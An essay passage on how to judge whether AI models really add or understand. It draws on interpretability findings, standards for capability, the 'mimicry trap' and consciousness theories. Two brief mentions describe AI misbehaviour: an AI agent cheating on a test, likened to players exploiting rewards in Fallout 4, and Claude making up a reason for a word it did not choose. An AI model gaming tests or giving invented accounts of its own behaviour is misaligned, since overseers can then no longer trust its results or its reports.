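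Restricting the allowed mappings also helps. Many researchers permit only linear ones, partly because later stages of a network can easily use information in that form. In the experiments with language models, linear mappings followed the model's actual ability during training much more closely than complicated ones did. But a linear mapping produced the false carry, so the restriction does not exclude every false mechanism. It can also exclude real ones, since some small networks store sequences in a form that no linear mapping captures. Researchers therefore need a reason to think the restriction suits the network they are studying.

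Tests on new inputs are hard to pass by overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, the match no longer held. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which internal variables found with linear mappings helped to predict how well models would perform on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a similar test when the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in the reference to the journal *Polymer*.

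Agreement between methods is good evidence if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two probes trained on the same sentences may share an error, so their agreement adds little. Makelov and colleagues had better evidence from another part of GPT-2 Small, where they looked for the model's record of which name came first. They found one direction by training it to change the output, and calculated another from the parts of the model that attend to the names. Copying either was enough, on average, to make the model score the wrong name above the right one. Both effects also survived a check like the one that had exposed the earlier direction. When the team removed the portion of each direction that had little effect on its own (13.9% and 2.2%), the trained direction's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and the calculated direction's from 111.5% to 106.5%.

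Precise predictions also make an explanation easier to trust. The explanation of the clock network is more secure than most because its formulas could replace hundreds of neurons without loss of accuracy.

Behavioural tests are therefore still needed alongside inspection. With enough translations, someone can match the table program to the carrying program on every pair in the table, but the two programs still give different results for 100 + 1, which is not in the table.

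## Deciding which mechanisms count as the real capability

Suppose an examiner avoids all these mistakes and knows exactly how a system produces its answers. She still can't say whether it "really" adds until she decides which ways of producing a sum count as adding. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the sum on one path and worked out its last digit on another. Two people could accept every detail of that account and still disagree about whether the model adds.

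### Three ways to add

A third program is loosely based on Claude's method. It sorts the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 bands of five, and has a rule for each pair of bands that gives the range of the sum. For 47 and 38, the bands are 45 to 49 and 35 to 39, so the sum must be between 80 and 88. Another set of rules uses the last digits of the two numbers to find the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. The only number from 80 to 88 that ends in 5 is 85, which the program prints. This works for all 10,000 pairs, because each range covers nine numbers in a row and no two of those have the same last digit.

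The rule program needs 400 rules about size and 100 about last digits. To handle numbers up to 999, it would need 40,000 rules about size, and the table program would need a million entries. The carrying program needs only 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

Most people would say that the carrying program adds and the table program doesn't. The rule program is harder to classify. It works out its answers, since none of its rules contains them, but it fails on 100 + 1 just as the table program does.

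People do not use a single method to add either. An adult has memorised 7 + 8, carries digits when adding on paper, and may turn 99 + 47 into 100 + 46 in her head. Few people could add two twenty-digit numbers without writing anything down. If "really adding" means always using one method that works for numbers of any length, most people do not really add in their heads.

### Four standards

One possible standard is similarity to human processing. An article in Scientific American applies it to judging the news. A person who reads a doubtful headline checks it against what she knows, considers the source's record and asks whether the events are plausible. According to the article, language models cannot carry out these steps, and often reach the same answers as people by a different route. For addition, this standard would favour the carrying program and exclude the clock network, which turned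 numbers into angles, even though it gets every sum on its clock right.

Millière and Rathkopf prefer to judge a mechanism by how broadly it generalises. They hold that a model with a table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply them to new cases, whereas a model with a general algorithm could be competent even if no human adds that way. This test works well for a table with gaps, but a complete table leaves no new cases to test within its range. Faulting the complete table requires asking what the model would do outside that range, and then deciding how wide a range is enough for competence.

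Under a third standard, economy, a system does better if it covers many cases with few stored parts. Economy can't be sufficient for understanding, though. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro points out that the file-compression program gzip exploits repetition in text without understanding any of it.

The fourth standard is whether the system has an internal model of its subject. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "understanding" has no agreed definition, but that some accounts require satisfactory internal representations of the world. Arithmetic is about quantities, and the carrying program does badly on this standard because it would run the same way if its digits were meaningless shapes, and nothing in it represents that 85 is closer to 86 than to 12. The rule program's bands represent size, though only roughly.

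| Standard | Table program | Rule program | Carrying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles how people add on paper | No | No | Yes |
| Works beyond 99 as it stands | No | No | Yes |
| Stored items for sums below 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 100, plus a carrying rule |
| Represents the size of numbers | No | Roughly | No |

All the facts in this table are available to anyone who can read the three programs. They do not settle which row matters.

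### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of connection, each requiring a different mechanism, rather than look for one standard for understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different forms in which the same thing can appear. It requires a feature that responds to all of these forms, responds more strongly to that thing than to anything else, and affects what the model does. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet meets these conditions. A feature that responded equally strongly to every famous landmark would fail the second condition, and one that later parts of the network did not use would fail the third.

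A network has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects things as they are connected in the world. For a fixed fact, the mechanism is a learned link between features, such as the link from Michael Jordan to basketball. For changing facts, it is an internal model that the network updates, such as the Othello network's model of the board. Li and colleagues left every game with one particular opening move out of that network's training. These were a quarter of the possible games, but the network still proposed legal moves in them. In a version trained on expert games, the choice of move also depended on distant squares that didn't affect whether the move was legal. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network treated the board as a connected whole.

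*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that explains them. It requires a circuit that computes the answers for a whole class of inputs, so that the network no longer needs the stored examples. Beckmann and Queloz's main case is the clock network. A circuit can be general without reaching this tier. An "induction head" completes repeated sequences, so if "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier in a text, it predicts "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works even on random strings, but Beckmann and Queloz count it only as a first step because it doesn't unify any facts.

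The clock network reaches the top tier even though it can only add on a clock, so reaching that tier doesn't show how much a system understands overall. Its circuit is also fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish this "crystallized" understanding from "fluid" understanding, which means finding a new principle when faced with a new kind of problem. They thought language models were much weaker at the fluid kind. The new construction in the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence that models now have some fluid understanding too, though we can't tell from the proof what mechanism produced it.

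The tiers are also hard to apply to a whole model because it can use several mechanisms at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". They describe a study of arguments such as "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions." The premises are absurd, but the conclusion follows from them as long as apples exist. Researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to plausibility could outweigh it. The model was therefore less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one with believable premises about fruit.

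The question of whether this model understands logic has no simple answer, because the model has a mechanism of the right kind but its answers don't always follow it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a model deserves less trust than a mind that tries to unify what it knows under a few principles. Experiments can help determine how much less by measuring how often the model rejects a valid argument because its content is implausible.

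Researchers can separate some of these mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues distinguished weights that matter across many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but left logical reasoning largely intact. This is evidence that the reasoning did not depend mainly on memorised passages, whichever standard is used to decide whether it counts as a real capability.

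### The mimicry trap

High standards can protect an opinion from evidence. In what Gilestro calls the *mimicry trap*, an observer starts out convinced that some kind of being cannot have an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the observer keeps the conviction by redescribing the behaviour as mere imitation.

One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in the 1770s. Printers refused to believe the poems were hers, and eighteen prominent men questioned her before attesting that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He did not say what her poems would have needed to change his mind. Gilestro compares the debate about AI only with the form of this reasoning, not with the wrong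 done to her.

People have been similarly reluctant to credit animals with real capabilities. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, even though the other bee had moved one further away. They had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements to copy. Gilestro, who studies insects, reports that people still dismiss such results as reflexes.

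Gilestro's remedy is to ask sceptics what would change their minds. Suppose AI models keep improving on unfamiliar problems, and researchers keep finding more sophisticated representations inside them. At what point would a sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? An acceptable answer must meet three conditions:

1. It names a test that somebody could run, with a measurable result.
2. The same result would count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
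3. The sceptic fixes it in advance and agrees to change their verdict if a system meets it.

Someone who doubts that a network carries when it adds can meet all three. She can agree that it does if deleting the supposed carry makes sums that need one come out ten too small, and copying it into other sums makes them ten too large. The argument for inspection therefore avoids the mimicry trap, as long as the person making it says what she expects to find.

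Gilestro thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument does fall into the trap. Floridi holds that intelligence requires processing meaning, and that language models process only the form of text. On this view, they lack intelligence whatever they do. Gilestro asks for independent evidence that the models process only form, and offers to withdraw the charge if Floridi can say what would count against his view.

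If "real" intelligence is a hidden property that makes no difference to behaviour or mechanism, every possible observation is equally likely whether or not a system has it. By Bayes' rule, no research could then show whether the system has it, and Gilestro concludes that we should stop positing such a property. This argument doesn't apply to people who demand a particular mechanism, as Block did, because inspection could reveal whether that mechanism is there. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, and asks only that critics who mean something else state their concept precisely.

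Gilestro adds a thought experiment in which the same language model arrives on an alien probe and nobody knows who built it. Many people would be more willing to call it intelligent than they are now. Part of that difference is reasonable, because they would be less likely to suspect that an alien machine had learned the signs of thought from human writing. But once researchers understood the model's mechanism, its origin should matter much less.

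A double standard can also affect how people interpret scores. Gilestro discusses a study by Loru and colleagues in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance. The study nevertheless called the models' success an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro is right that this is an odd way to treat the better performer, but the models may have read about the sources' reputations in training, so their scores don't show whether they weighed any evidence.

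### Flattering pictures of human thought

People may also fail the standards they set for machines. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging a nonhuman against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, some critics have said that neural networks do not "really" learn because real learning requires being able to justify what one has learned by formal demonstration. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Buckner regards words such as "real" and "genuine" as honorifics, which critics can redefine each time a system meets the old definition.

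People's explanations of their own behaviour are a good example of the exaggeration. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between two options, and the experimenter secretly gives them the one they rejected. When asked why they chose it, most give reasons, often without noticing the switch. Claude similarly made up a reason for a word that the experimenter had inserted into its response. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that people explain their remarks by giving reasons, never by reporting what their neurons did. Critics who fault a model for being unable to describe its own activations are therefore holding it to a standard that no person meets.

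People exploit badly designed rewards too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found that they could gain experience points by building and dismantling copper statues, and some did this for twelve hours at a stretch. This doesn't mean they misunderstood the game, and an AI agent that cheats on a test may likewise understand the task.

The bias also affects scoring. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of 363 articles, finds that popular arguments against machine cognition often rely on an idealised view of human cognition.

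These comparisons remove some bad reasons for thinking that people and models differ, but they don't show that the two work alike. For instance, a person and a model may both invent reasons, but by entirely different processes. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes the opposite mistake of concluding that human thought works like a language model because the two produce similar words. Buckner's article doesn't draw that conclusion. It answers four specific criticisms of neural networks and leaves language aside.

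Millière and Rathkopf describe a related bias, about methods rather than scores. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that if a model solves a problem in a way people don't, its solution must lack generality. Like Block, who was willing to call his Martians intelligent, they accept that a capable system could have a quite different design. One objection is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not be a condition of success. If an ability is defined as requiring neurons, computers lack it by definition, whatever experiments show.

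### What a sceptic can fairly ask

Scepticism can still be reasonable if it is specific. Gilestro lists several reasonable grounds for it, including that a model's words may be unconnected to perception and action, that it may have no goals of its own, and that tests may reward fluency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Yildirim and Paul's proposal that models have only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that help with prediction but do not amount to a grounded grasp of concepts. To make this proposal testable, a sceptic has to say what someone with a grounded grasp could do that a good predictor could not, or how the two would differ internally.

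*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests some modest requirements for understanding a subject. A system should be able to keep track of what is happening, use its diagnosis to act effectively, and explain correctly why the action worked. It can have some of these abilities without the others. One mechanic may hear that an engine is faulty but be unable to fix it, while another may fix it but give the wrong reason why the repair worked. Each lacks an ability that people ordinarily expect of a mechanic who understands engines, and an examiner can test for that ability without appealing to a hidden essence.

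John Wentworth tried to explain what he meant by such doubts in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, an essay that predates the AI proofs of 2026. He admits that he began with a feeling that something was missing, and that the feeling would remain even if all his explanations were wrong. The feeling alone would not meet Gilestro's conditions, but Wentworth's explanations come closer.

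Wentworth imagines cutting a map of the world into pieces and putting them in a bag. A human-like mind would assemble them into one map, but he suggests that a language model leaves them in the bag. It can join three or four pieces to answer a question, but it would never notice that the pieces can't all fit together. Suppose one piece shows the church north of the mill, another shows the mill north of the school, and a third shows the school north of the church. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Wentworth had seen models make a similar mistake in proofs, where they defined a symbol and later used it as if it meant something else.

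This claim about mechanism leads to predictions about behaviour. One commenter proposed mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to reconstruct both. Others objected that people hold contradictory beliefs for years. One of them had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before realising that two of his rules of thumb contradicted each other. Wentworth conceded that larger models could assemble larger consistent pieces, but thought that people could notice and repair inconsistencies without a bigger brain.

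The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of his claim. Lean rejects a proof that uses a symbol in two incompatible ways, so these proofs show that AI systems can produce long, consistent arguments. A model might still do this by writing inconsistent drafts and repairing whatever the checker rejects. Researchers could test whether it has a unified picture from the start by examining its first drafts, or by changing its internal record of what a symbol means and checking whether every later use changes too.

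### Consciousness as the limiting case

Defining the word can settle a disagreement about what counts as addition. It does not seem to settle one about consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be a system, because most people think there is a fact about whether a system feels pain however anyone defines the word. Theories also differ on which mechanism matters. According to global workspace theory, the mechanism must make selected information available throughout the system, so the small set of widely available concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude might be relevant. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within the hardware, so the same program might be conscious on one kind of machine and not on another. Some people think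 that only living things can be conscious.

Even a perfect description of a model would support only conditional conclusions, such as "if global workspace theory is true, this system is conscious". Intervening on the model doesn't remove the condition. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes an internal direction that affects whether models claim to be conscious. Changing it also made their answers to a large social survey more like people's. This helps explain what controls the claim, but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

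### Choosing a standard for a purpose

For most other abilities, the right standard depends on why someone is asking. Buckner lists several reasons for comparing minds and machines, including engineering, scientific modelling and decisions about ethical or legal status.

A shopkeeper whose prices never reach 100 can use any of the three adding programs. An engineer who will rely on a system for untested inputs should care about breadth, so she has good reason to look for a general mechanism and to check that cruder ones don't override it. Economy is a useful clue for her, because a few rules that cover every case leave less room for hidden exceptions than thousands of separate ones. It doesn't matter to her whether people use the same method.

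Human-like processing matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to explain how children add. Her model should make the same mistakes as children, such as being out by ten after forgetting to carry, and for the same reasons. The clock network would be useless to her because it never forgets to carry. She can require human-like processing without chauvinism because she is trying to explain the human process.

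The breadth and economy of a mechanism don't help much in judging moral standing, which on many views depends on whether a being can suffer or has interests of its own. A calculator adds better than any baby, but people worry about hurting the baby and not about switching off the calculator. Someone deciding how to treat an AI system may therefore have to act before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right, and weigh the harm of ignoring a being that can suffer against the burden of protecting one that can't.
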